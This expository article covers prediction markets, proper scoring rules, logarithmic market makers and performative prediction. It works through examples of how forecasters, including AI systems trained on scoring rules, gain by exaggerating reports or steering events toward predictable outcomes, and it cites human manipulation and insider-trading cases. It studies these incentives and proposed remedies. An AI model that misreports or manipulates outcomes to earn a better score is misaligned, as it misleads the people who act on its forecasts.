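# Self-fulfilling predictions and outcome manipulation in AI-run forecasting markets

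## How a forecasting market pays for accuracy, and what it assumes

A forecasting market, more often called a prediction market, trades contracts whose payout depends on a future event. People read a contract's price as the probability of the event. Traders make money by being right, so they have a reason to trade on what they know. The University of Iowa has run such markets on presidential elections, Hewlett-Packard has run them on its printer sales, and public exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket now list contracts on politics, sport and the economy.

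That reasoning depends on betting on an event being separate from bringing it about. The two can overlap when the published forecast changes what people do, when a trader can cause the event, or when someone uses the price to decide what to do. In those cases, the market may reward traders for influencing the outcome instead of predicting it accurately. This problem predates AI, but it matters more once the traders are AI systems, some of them trained on much the same formulas that such markets use to pay people.

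### From a contract to a probability

The simplest contract pays one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *Designing Markets for Prediction* (Chen and Pennock, 2010) uses the example of a contract on whether avian flu turns up in the United States before a set date. Suppose the contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks the chance is 70%. She gains 40 cents with probability 0.7 and loses 60 cents with probability 0.3, so she expects to make 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = 10 cents per contract, which is the difference between her estimate and the price. If she is risk-neutral, meaning she cares only about expected money, she keeps buying until the price reaches 70 cents. Someone who puts the chance at 50% sells at 60 cents for the same expected gain. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down, so *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) treats the price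 as a consensus estimate of the probability.

Traders with more money to stake have more influence on the price, so it is only loosely a consensus. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites theoretical work in which the price comes close to the traders' average belief, but that work assumes traders are well informed, risk-averse and limited in how much they can bet. Prediction markets have still done fairly well in practice. In the comparisons that Hanson collected, the Iowa market was more accurate than major opinion polls 451 times out of 596, and Hewlett-Packard's internal markets beat the official sales forecast 6 times out of 8, though that is a small sample.

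### Paying one forecaster for the truth

A market needs people who disagree, but a sponsor with only one expert can pay her by a scoring rule, which is a formula that turns her stated probability and the actual outcome into a payment. The obvious formula, which pays her in dollars the probability she gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. If she believes an event has a 70% chance and reports r, she expects 0.7r + 0.3(1 − r) = 0.3 + 0.4r dollars, which rises with r, so her best report is 100%.

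A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster the most, in expectation, when she reports her true belief, provided the report does not affect the event. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) write S(p, q) for the expected score of someone who reports p when the outcome follows the probabilities q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every p and q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum.

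Two strictly proper rules recur throughout the subject. The Brier score is −(r − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome: ln r if the event happens, ln(1 − r) otherwise. For a forecaster who believes 70%, the expected scores come out like this:

| Report | Naive rule | Brier | Logarithmic |
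|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 60% | 0.54 | −0.220 | −0.632 |
| 70% | 0.58 | −0.210 | −0.611 |
| 80% | 0.62 | −0.220 | −0.639 |
| 90% | 0.66 | −0.250 | −0.765 |

Reporting 70% gives the highest expected score of all possible reports, not just those in the rows chosen. The expected Brier score equals −0.21 − (r − 0.7)², so it falls by the square of the distance between the report and 0.7. The expected logarithmic score has slope 0.7/r − 0.3/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = 0.7. The logarithmic rule penalizes overconfidence much more heavily, since a forecaster who gave probability zero to what then happens loses an infinite amount. The negative signs don't matter here because a sponsor can add a fixed fee without changing which report is best.

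### The logarithmic market maker

Paying ten experts this way costs ten times as much as paying one and gives the sponsor ten different forecasts. An ordinary exchange would combine the forecasts, but a lone expert would have nobody to trade with. Also, since one trader's gain is another's loss, a rational trader should wonder what the other trader knows. By what economists call the "no-trade theorem", rational, risk-neutral traders would never trade with each other.

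The standard solution to both problems is an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, designed the version based on the logarithmic rule. The sponsor posts an opening forecast. Anyone can then replace the current forecast with her own, and she receives the score of her forecast and pays the score of the one she replaced. If the outcome that occurs had probability p_old before her trade and p_new after it, she receives b × (ln p_new − ln p_old), where b sets the stakes, so she is paid for how much she improves the forecast. She cannot change the score of the earlier forecast, so her best report is the same as under the plain logarithmic rule, and she expects a profit whenever her belief differs from the current forecast.

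*Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets* (Ghoneim and Williamson, 2012) gives a small example in which a software company wants to know whether a program will ship in March or June, and opens a market at 50% with b = 1. One trader thinks a March release is 40% likely and moves the forecast to 40%. A second trader thinks it is 70% likely and then moves the forecast to 70%. The expected gains are taken from the paper, and the payments for each outcome follow from the formula.

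| | Chance of March | Gain she expects | If March | If June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trader | 50% → 40% | +0.020 | −0.223 | +0.182 |
| Second trader | 40% → 70% | +0.184 | +0.560 | −0.693 |
| Sponsor pays in total | 50% → 70% | | 0.336 | −0.511 |

The sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and closing forecasts. The 40% report cancels out because the next trader pays what the trader who made it receives. On a yes/no question that starts at 50%, the sponsor therefore pays the most when the closing forecast gives 100% to the outcome that happens. That payment is b × ln(1/0.5) = b ln 2, or about 0.69b. If b is 100 dollars, the sponsor never pays more than 69.31 dollars, however many people trade. For m outcomes that start out equally likely, the maximum is b ln m.

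*Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) shows that if the opening forecast is the sponsor's own belief, the sponsor's maximum expected cost is b times the entropy of that forecast (a measure of its uncertainty), or about 0.33b for a forecast of 10%. But if the 10% event happens and traders predicted it, the actual cost can reach b ln 10, about 2.3b.

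Traders don't need to see the logarithms, because the same mechanism can sell contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens, at a price that rises as people buy. With b at 100 dollars and a price of 50 cents, a trader who wants to raise the price to 60 cents buys about 40.5 "yes" contracts for 22.31 dollars. She gains 18.23 dollars if the event happens and loses 22.31 dollars if it does not, exactly as the scoring formula gives for a move from 50% to 60%. The choice of b is a compromise, because a few purchases move the price sharply when b is low, and a large volume of trade barely moves it when b is high. A forum post, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, interprets b as what the sponsor pays per unit of information.

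Honest trading is the best strategy for someone who trades with the market maker only once, but Chen and Pennock point out that a trader who can return later may bluff, misleading the others and then profiting from their mistakes.

### The assumption about influence

All of this assumes that the probability of the event does not depend on the forecaster's report. The computer scientist John McCarthy stated this condition in 1956 in *Measures of the Value of Information*, where his assumption (iv) is that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast can influence the predicted event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption.

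In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he states his real probabilities. A weatherman cannot affect the weather he forecasts. McCarthy also wanted the weatherman to run the experiments that his client would run in his place, and found that the right payment amounts to selling him the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather. That result suggested the more general conjecture that if a contractor's actions wholly determine how a business does, the only way to motivate him fully is to sell him the business. McCarthy expected impossibility theorems for cases where the result depends on several people, though he admitted he had none. A trader who can affect what she bets on is more like the contractor than the weatherman, but a forecasting market pays her only for her forecasts.

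An honest forecaster who believes an event has probability p has an expected Brier score of −p(1 − p). That is −0.25 when the event is a coin toss, −0.09 when it is 90% likely and zero when it is certain, so more predictable events earn higher expected scores. A weatherman can't change how predictable the weather is, so this gives him no reason to lie. But someone who can influence the event has a reason to push its probability toward zero or one, whichever is easier, and then forecast it correctly. Her forecasts could be excellent throughout. Properness doesn't prevent this, because it only makes honest reporting the best strategy for a given probability and doesn't remove the incentive to change that probability.

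Influence can enter by three routes, and the remedies differ, so they are worth keeping apart.

Sometimes a forecast changes the event it predicts, even though the forecaster does nothing except forecast. For example, a traffic service predicts a jam on a bridge, so drivers take another road and the jam never forms. A forecast can also make the event more likely. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts a run on a bank, and whose readers then decide whether to withdraw their money. A prediction is called performative if it changes the probability of what it predicts, and a fixed point if it is still correct after people have reacted to it.

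A trader may also move the event by some other means, which is outcome manipulation. Chen and Pennock give the example of a company that runs a market on when its software will ship, in which one of the developers trades. If "late" contracts cost 20 cents and he buys a thousand of them, he has staked 200 dollars and stands to gain 800 by leaving a bug unfixed. Other markets settle on the price of an asset traded elsewhere. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies traders who push the asset's price because their contracts settle on it, and finds that other traders in the prediction market lose money and that prices in the asset's own market become less informative.

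The remaining route is through the person who reads the price and uses it to choose an action. Hanson mentions estimates of a company's share price given that it dismisses its chief executive. If the board compares that estimate with one given that she stays, and follows the higher number, it is using a decision market: a set of markets, one for each possible action, whose prices determine or inform which action is taken. Futarchy is Hanson's proposal to govern by decision markets, in which people choose the goal and market prices are used to select the policy expected to meet it. McCarthy's condition fails here on the payer's side, because the board buys the forecast in order to act on it. Trades on the action not taken are void and refunded, so a trader who bids up one price helps to decide which bets will count.

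### Price manipulation and insider trading

Price manipulation is trading to push the price away from what the trader believes it should be, for a gain outside the market or later in it. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) recounts that politicians have often bet on themselves to make their chances look better. Such bets distort the price but may not change the election result. Manipulation is hard to prove because it depends on what the trader believed. In 2024 a French national bet 45 million dollars on Donald Trump on Polymarket and, according to *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, pushed up Trump's odds for a while. This was not manipulation if he thought the odds were too low. If voters or donors follow the odds, a candidate who distorts the price can also affect the election itself.

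An insider knows the outcome, or something close to it, and doesn't need to influence it. In April 2026, US prosecutors brought the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) reports that they charged an Army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information about a US operation in Venezuela to make roughly $410,000 on Polymarket. Whatever its other faults, insider trading tends to make the price more accurate, whereas outcome manipulation distorts the outcome the price was supposed to measure. The worry is that the same people are often in a position to do both.

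Regulators make similar distinctions. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) lists misuse of confidential information, attempts to influence the event and misleading statements that move prices as separate grounds for discipline or liability in the United States. Exchanges regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator, may list only contracts "not readily susceptible to manipulation", according to Mondaq's *CFTC Regulatory Developments On Prediction Markets And Event Contracts*. This rule is about as close as the law comes to McCarthy's assumption, but it is aimed at misconduct, not at legitimate responses to a forecast, such as a driver avoiding a predicted jam.

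### What "AI-run" covers

An AI-run market is a forecasting market in which AI systems do most of the trading. The term covers two different settings, one of which is the public exchange. *Prediction Arena* (2026) lets AI models trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, with tools for placing orders and searching the web. On Polymarket, the models choose which markets to trade from the entire exchange. A public exchange becomes AI-run when agents like these account for most of its trading. They bet on the same elections and prices as everyone else, and they may also be able to affect the world by means other than trading.

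The other setting is a closed market of AI forecasters, built to advise whoever runs it. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested the basic mechanism by giving AI agents private pieces of information and letting them trade. The median market pooled the information well in the easier set-ups and worse in the harder ones. An advisory market adds a person who acts on the answer, as in the earlier example of the board and its chief executive.

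The score that determines a trader's payment can also be used to train an AI trader. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic score is, with the sign reversed, the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise when they train large language models. Collecting winnings doesn't change a human trader, but if developers use the score to train an AI forecaster, training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a good score, whether that was predicting better or making the world more predictable.

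## Forecasts that change what they forecast

When a published forecast changes the event it predicts, the forecaster's incentives depend on how strongly people react. If r is the published forecast, f(r) is the probability of the event once people have reacted to it. For a weather forecast, f is flat, since a 30% chance of rain stays at 30% whatever the forecaster announces. It slopes upward for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run and downward for a traffic service's forecast of a jam. The slope measures the forecaster's influence. If it is 0.5, raising the forecast by ten percentage points raises the true probability by five.

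A fixed point is a forecast for which f(r) = r. Suppose a jam on a bridge is 90% likely if the traffic service forecasts a 0% chance of one, 40% likely if it forecasts 100%, and changes linearly in between, so that f(r) = 0.9 − 0.5r. The fixed point is 60%, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. A forecast of 90% is self-defeating, meaning that publishing it makes it wrong, because the chance of a jam falls to 45%. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast self-fulfilling only if it causes itself to be correct. In everyday usage, the term covers any forecast that makes the event more likely, even if the number turns out wrong.

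### Whether a correct forecast exists

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves, because people act on them. In *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount the reply that Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave in 1954. Let f be the function that gives the probability resulting from each published forecast. On a square graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side, a forecast is correct where the curve of f meets the diagonal, because the two values are equal there. The curve can't be below the diagonal at a forecast of 0% or above it at 100%, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at least one forecast stays correct after publication.

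If the probability of an outcome does not change continuously with the forecast, there may be no forecast that stays accurate once published. Boeken and colleagues give a stylized Covid example in which officials order social distancing if the forecast chance of a surge in cases is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the surge. Any forecast above 50% makes the surge impossible, while any other forecast makes it certain. They avoid the problem by forecasting cases separately with and without distancing, which is close to what a decision market does.

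How often this happens is disputed. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites critics who think the 1954 result rarely applies because continuous reactions are so unrealistic. The objection seems strongest where one official acts at a fixed threshold. It seems weaker for the bridge, because although each driver either takes it or doesn't, thousands of drivers with different thresholds produce a fairly smooth curve.

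In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that even without continuity, a forecaster who chooses her forecasts partly at random can always be calibrated, and can learn to be so efficiently. Calibrated means that events she calls 50% likely happen about half the time. In the Covid example, she could toss a coin to choose between 49.9% and 50.1%. Cases would surge half the time, so her forecasts of roughly 50% would be right on average, though this is a weaker kind of correctness than Morgenstern had in mind.

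Continuity guarantees one fixed point but permits several. In the bank-run example of Oesterheld and colleagues, the probability of a run is

f(r) = r − 1.5 × (r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9).

The last term is zero at 10%, 60% and 90%, so each of these forecasts is correct if the newspaper publishes it. At other values, readers' reactions make the chance of a run higher or lower than the forecast. A forecast of 50% produces a 47.6% chance of a run, and a forecast of 70% produces a 71.8% chance.

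### Why the Brier rule rewards a wrong forecast

Suppose that a sponsor pays a single forecaster by the Brier rule, and that f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r. The fixed point is 60%. If she reports it, her expected squared error, or loss, is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she reports 100%, the event becomes 80% likely and her expected loss is 0.8 × 0² + 0.2 × 1² = 0.20, so she does better by overstating the true chance by 20 points. For this f, her expected loss is 0.3 − 0.1r, which is lowest when she reports 100%.

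With a weaker effect, f(r) = 0.45 + 0.25r, the fixed point is still 60% but the best report is 65%, which makes the true chance 61.25%. The reason is easier to see after splitting the expected loss into two parts:

expected loss = f(r)(1 − f(r)) + (r − f(r))².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how wrong the forecast is.

| Effect | Report | True chance | Unpredictability | Error | Expected loss |
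|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Stronger | 80% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Stronger | 100% | 80% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Weaker | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Weaker | 65% | 61.25% | 0.23734 | 0.00141 | 0.23875 |
| Weaker | 100% | 70% | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

An ordinary forecaster can't change how predictable the outcome is, so she minimizes her error by telling the truth. A forecaster with influence can accept some error in exchange for a more predictable outcome. Close to the fixed point, a small exaggeration adds an error equal to the square of its size, while the gain in predictability is proportional to its size. Some exaggeration therefore improves her score, unless the fixed point is at 50%, where a small move in either direction makes almost no difference to predictability.

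Self-defeating forecasts distort the report in the opposite direction. On the bridge, where the correct forecast is 60%, the traffic service gets its best Brier score by reporting 57.5%. The lower forecast keeps more drivers on the bridge, which raises the chance of a jam to 61.25%.

### How large the error can be

Switching to another proper rule does not remove the incentive. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with a general description of such rules. Let G(r) be the expected payment to someone who reports r when r is the true chance. For every strictly proper rule, G curves upward; for the Brier rule it is −r(1 − r), which is lowest at 50%. If the forecaster's best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

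r − f(r) = f′(r) × G′(r) / G″(r),

where the primes mark first and second derivatives. The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, f′(r) is her influence, G′(r) is how quickly honest pay changes as the event becomes more likely, and G″(r) is how heavily the rule punishes a small misreport. For the Brier rule the right side is f′(r) × (r − 0.5). With the weaker effect above this gives 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375, which is the gap between 65% and 61.25%.

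At a fixed point the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. That happens only by coincidence, when f is exactly flat there or the pay for an honest forecast is lowest there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is both correct and the best one to report. This holds even when f's slope is below one everywhere, so that changing the forecast shifts the true probability by a smaller amount and only one forecast is correct.

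These errors can be large enough to matter. Under the Brier rule, the error can be as large as half the steepest slope of f, so a forecaster who can move the true chance by one point for every ten points of forecast might be wrong by up to five points. Under the logarithmic rule, the maximum error is smaller, at about 0.22 times that slope. With the stronger effect above, a forecaster paid by the logarithmic rule reports about 82%, which makes the true chance about 71%. She doesn't report 100% because the penalty for being wrong would be infinite.

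In their simulations with two outcomes, these limits were exact for slopes up to 0.5. At higher slopes the largest errors shrank, because nearly any forecast comes true as the slope approaches one. This is unwelcome, since the forecaster can then choose an extreme forecast and be almost right.

Oesterheld and colleagues simulated a forecaster scored by the Brier rule on questions with five possible outcomes. They generated 1,000 random linear functions, each turning the five published probabilities into five actual ones, and computed the best report for each. They abandoned 52 runs that took longer than two minutes, leaving 948. The mean error was 0.100, and the mean distance from the best report to the fixed point was 0.152. These are straight-line distances across all five probabilities, so moving about seven percentage points from one outcome to another gives a distance of 0.1. The middle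 half of the errors fell between 0.042 and 0.138. Errors tended to be larger when the forecast had more influence, but the correlation was only about 0.31. They correlated somewhat more strongly (0.41) with the fixed point's distance from an even split.

The simulation shows that sizable errors are common for arbitrary reactions of this kind, but it can't show how strongly people react to real forecasts. If hardly anyone reads a forecast, f is almost flat, and the formula allows almost no error.

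### Paying for the correct forecast

The sponsor can reduce this error by choosing a scoring rule for which G″ is large compared with G′. If G′(r) = e^(Kr), then G′/G″ = 1/K at every r and the error is f′(r)/K, which the sponsor can make as small as he likes by raising K. Oesterheld and colleagues use this method to prove that, for yes/no questions, if the sponsor knows an upper limit on the slope of f, some proper scoring rule keeps the best report within any chosen distance of the truth.

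The stakes under this rule differ greatly between questions. To keep the error below one point when the slope may reach 0.5, K must be 50. A misreport of a given size then lowers the forecaster's expected score about 4,160 times as much when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. A human expert could gain or lose millions of dollars on some questions and only small change on others. An AI model trained on such a rule might become very accurate near 2/3 and careless near 1/2. The researchers also prove that the stakes must vary exponentially under any rule that limits the error in this way, even among questions whose chances all lie between 1/4 and 3/4.

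No such repair exists for questions with three or more outcomes. With two outcomes, a forecaster can only move her report up or down, but with three she can also move it sideways, along a line of forecasts that would all have the same expected score if they were honest. Small misreports along that line lower her expected score only slightly. Oesterheld and colleagues take an arbitrary proper rule and construct an f in which a sideways misreport shifts the true probabilities toward ones that give her a higher expected score, so she gains by lying. The error they show to be unavoidable is small, about 1.3% of the steepest slope when influence is weak. Their theorem rules out a perfect rule, but a fairly good one may still exist.

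Another approach is to check up on the forecaster. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, supposes that the event has a probability p before anyone publishes a forecast, and that an audit may catch and fine an expert who reports something else. In his "drift" model, publication pulls the true chance part of the way toward the report: f(r) = αr + (1 − α)p. Both of the upward-sloping examples above have this form, with p = 0.6. If the audit's expected cost to the expert is (k/2)(r − p)², then under the Brier rule her best report is

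r = p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α),

so long as k is large enough to keep the denominator positive and the result lies between 0 and 1. With α = 0.25 she reports 65% if there are no audits, 62.5% if k is 1 and 60.5% if k is 9. Heavier fines bring her closer to 60% but never all the way there, because the expected fine for a tiny misreport grows with its square while her gain grows in proportion. Chan proves that the same is true of every strictly proper rule, for any p other than 0, 50% or 100%.

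His solution is to pay the expert a flat fee instead of paying for accuracy, and to audit her. Only the audits then depend on her report, so she reports p exactly. This resembles a salary with a risk of dismissal for misconduct. Chan acknowledges the assumption that the chance of failing an audit rises with the distance between the report and p, so the auditor must already know something about p. An inaccurate forecast may look just as plausible as the accurate one. An auditor might demand a human institution's working papers, but it is unclear how anyone would fine an algorithm. A flat fee also gives the expert no reason to work out p.

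Also, p is the chance before publication, which need not be a fixed point. In Chan's "reversion" model, a confident forecast makes the event less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who looks sure to win stay at home. If p is 90% and the expert reports 90%, the candidate's true chance falls to 64.4%. A forecast of about 78% would have been correct after publication, but the audit would penalize the expert for giving it.

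### Why retraining leads to a fixed point

All of these repairs assume a forecaster who knows f and takes it into account. Machine-learning researchers usually start from a model that does neither. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two standards for such a model. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss when each is tested on the data that arise after people react to it. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model's release produces. For probability forecasts scored by a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

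Their example is a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. A known feature X, equal to +1 or −1, shifts the chance of heads by μX, and publishing the forecast 0.5 + θX shifts it by a further εθX. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.075 and ε = 0.25, the stable forecast for X = +1 is 60% and the optimal forecast is 65%, as in the weaker example above.

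Developers often deal with changing data by retraining: they release a model, record what happens, fit a new model to the record and release that. If each new forecast has to match the record, it equals f(r), the frequency that the last forecast, r, produced. With f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r and a first forecast of 50%, the next forecasts are 55%, 57.5% and 58.75%, each halving the remaining distance to 60%. The forecasts don't continue toward 100%, even though 100% would earn a better score. Developers fit each new model to outcomes already in the record, and a forecast of 100% is a very poor fit to a record in which the event happened 60% of the time. It would earn the better score only if they published it and people reacted to it.

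Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if three conditions hold. The loss must curve upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount (strong convexity), its gradient must change smoothly, and people must not react too strongly to the predictions. For a yes/no forecast with squared error, the last condition means the slope of f stays between −1 and 1. If any condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose the chance of a jam is 1 − r, where r is the forecast. A forecast of 50% is correct, but if a service starts at 60%, jams occur 40% of the time. It then forecasts 40%, jams occur 60% of the time, and the forecast keeps alternating between 60% and 40%.

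Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning and steering. A new model can reduce its loss by fitting current conditions better (learning) or by changing them (steering). In the stronger example, moving the forecast from 60% to 100% would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.40 if the event stayed 60% likely. But the new forecast steers the event's chance to 80%, which cuts the loss from 0.40 to 0.20. Ordinary retraining rewards only learning, while a procedure that compares how different forecasts scored after publication also rewards steering.

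The stable forecast can be far from the one with the lowest loss. Suppose that when the forecast is r, the event's probability is f(r) = 0.1 + 0.8r. The only fixed point is 50%, and retraining converges to it, but its expected loss of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Reporting 0% or 100% would reduce the loss to 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the gap between a stable model and the best one can be arbitrarily large. Perdomo proves a similar result for calibration: a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have the highest squared error available and explain none of the variation in outcomes.

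Whether this counts against stability depends on what the forecast is for. 50% is the only honest answer, even though it is the worst possible one for someone who wants predictable events. Users of a forecasting market read the price as a probability, so honesty seems the better standard there.

Stability is also easier to check than optimality. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that the data from one release are enough to test whether a model is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires knowing how people would react to every alternative.

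### Choosing among correct forecasts

When f has several fixed points, honesty alone doesn't determine the forecast. In the bank-run example, the expected Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%. A forecaster who limits herself to correct forecasts therefore has no financial reason to prefer a sound bank to a collapsing one. If she is willing to be slightly wrong, she has a financial reason to prefer the collapse. Reporting 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and gives her the lowest expected loss, 0.054. Among low forecasts, the best is roughly 3%, with an expected loss of about 0.078.

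Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a fixed point lying between two others never pays the most. On a yes/no question, the exponential rule makes the highest fixed point pay the most, and its mirror image makes the lowest pay the most. A sponsor who knows that a bank run would be bad could at least use the mirror-image rule to reward the low forecast.

With retraining, the starting forecast determines which fixed point the model reaches. A model that begins at 59% drifts down to 10%, and one that begins at 61% drifts up to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues think this is probably safer than letting a forecaster choose the fixed point that pays her most, because no goal drives the result. That is a reasonable argument about motives, but it doesn't protect depositors whose newspaper happens to start at 61%.

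When a forecast helps cause the outcome it predicts, the problem may not be visible in the records. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges him a high interest rate, which makes him more likely to default. If the bank retrains its model on the results, its forecasts for such applicants may become perfectly accurate, even though more of them might have repaid at a lower rate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points, where retraining no longer changes the model, to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the model.

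People sometimes make a forecast to prevent the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe US school districts that predict each student's chance of graduating so that they can help the students with low chances. If the help works, the low forecasts turn out to be wrong. A district that then retrains its model for accuracy could raise those students' forecasts and withdraw the help that made them graduate.

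Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using honest forecasters only where there is exactly one fixed point and it is desirable. The sponsor needs to know a good deal about f to check both conditions, but in their model only the forecaster knows f.

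## When many traders set the price

A lone forecaster exaggerates because the public reacts to her forecast. In a market, people react to a price that many traders have moved, so each trader has less influence over the event. When that influence is small enough, exaggerating makes a trader's forecast less accurate while barely making the event more predictable. Competition might therefore keep prices close to what traders believe, without any special scoring rule.

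### Why small traders report honestly

Oesterheld and colleagues examine this in a simplified market. Every trader submits one forecast at the same moment, and a proper scoring rule determines her pay. The price is the average of the forecasts, weighted by each trader's share w of the market's capital. In a Nash equilibrium, where no trader can do better by changing only her own forecast, the gap between her forecast and the true chance is at most

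w × |f′| × |G′| / G″.

This is the formula for the lone forecaster's error, multiplied by w. If every trader's share is small, the forecasts, the price and the true chance are close together, so the price is near a fixed point.

The paper gives no worked example, but one is easy to calculate from its model. If f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r, the correct forecast is 60%, but a lone forecaster paid by the Brier rule reports 100%. When n forecasters have equal shares, each can move the price by only 1/n of any change in her own report, so her best report satisfies r − f = (0.5/n) × (r − 0.5). All the forecasters face the same condition, so with two or more of them, each reports 0.6 + 0.1/(n − 1).

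| Forecasters | Price | True chance | Expected loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 2 | 70% | 65% | 0.230 |
| 10 | 61.1% | 60.6% | 0.239 |
| 100 | 60.1% | 60.05% | 0.240 |

Adding one competitor cuts the distortion from 40 points to 10. Competition also makes the forecasters worse off, since each would have a loss of only 0.200 if they all agreed to report 100%. Such an agreement is hard to keep. If ten forecasters have promised to report 100%, one who reports 81% instead cuts her own loss to 0.166, while the event's chance falls only from 80% to 79%. But if the forecasters choose their reports jointly, they behave like one forecaster and report 100%. The distortion therefore depends more on the number of independent decisions than on the number of traders, which becomes a problem when many traders are copies of one AI model.

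Economists would call this market power. As Oesterheld and colleagues recount, Hardt and colleagues (2022) define a firm's performative power as the degree to which its predictions can influence the outcome. They show that in equilibrium this power sets an upper limit on how far the firm departs from what it would do if it took the outcome as given. In the example, a forecaster who raises her report by ten points raises the event's chance by 5/n points, or 2.5 points with two forecasters and 0.05 points with a hundred.

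One large trader can make the price inaccurate even when the small traders' forecasts are correct. Suppose one trader supplies half the capital and thousands of small traders supply the rest. By the same calculation, the large trader reports 66%, the small traders report 62%, the price is 64% and the true chance is 62%. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a reader might then do better to look at the individual forecasts, although if everyone did that, people would no longer be reacting to the price and the model would no longer apply.

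The theorem also assumes that all traders know f. It does not establish that an equilibrium exists or determine which fixed point the market reaches. In the bank-run example, small traders have no reason to leave any of the three correct forecasts, because no single trader can shift the price to another. Competition removes the incentive to pick the most profitable fixed point without giving traders a reason to pick the one that is best for depositors.

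### The pay formula and the last trader

Hanson's market maker also subtracts the score of the forecast that the trader replaced. When forecasts influence the event, a trader who moves the event also changes that score. Oesterheld and colleagues leave out the subtraction on the grounds that it doesn't affect the game, which is not quite right in this case.

*Mercados de predicción y predicciones performativas*, by Schitter and Abriola, includes a subtraction of this kind. Traders forecast in several simultaneous rounds, and only the last round's price affects the event. Each trader earns her own score minus the score of the median forecast among the others. Small traders' forecasts again end up close to the true chance. The paper's formula replaces G′ at the trader's own forecast with G′ at her forecast minus G′ at the median. This difference is zero when everyone reports the same number.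 In the example above, two forecasters paid this way would both report 60% instead of 70%.

Assuming that the price averages traders' forecasts can also understate the last trader's influence. When a market maker takes trades one at a time, the last trader sets the closing price, however many people traded before her. If people react to the closing price and she knows that she is last, her weight is effectively one. If she finds the price at 50%, the forecast she replaces has the same score whatever happens, so she is in the same position as a lone forecaster. Under the logarithmic rule, she moves the price to about 82%. If earlier traders have already brought the price to 60%, she has almost nothing to gain from moving it. A sponsor can reduce the last trader's weight by publishing an average over the closing days instead of the final price.

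### Trading at a loss to move the price

The traders discussed so far want only a good score, but some people want a particular price and will pay to get it. Before the 1999 Berlin state election, a party hoping to influence voters emailed its members to encourage them to buy its contracts, and the price moved for a while. In 2005 and 2006, GE Energy let employees trade contracts on ideas for new technology and funded the ideas with the highest average price over the last five days, so anyone with a favorite idea had a reason to overpay for its contracts. Chen, Gao and colleagues mention both cases in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, which analyzes traders whose income from outside the market depends on the price.

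Their main example is a market on how severe the coming flu season will be. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses the market to decide how much vaccine to buy. A vaccine company has private evidence about the flu and wants a high price. In the model, the company trades first, with a logarithmic market maker. Another trader sees the company's trade and then sets the final price. The question is whether he can learn anything from that trade, given that he knows what the company wants.

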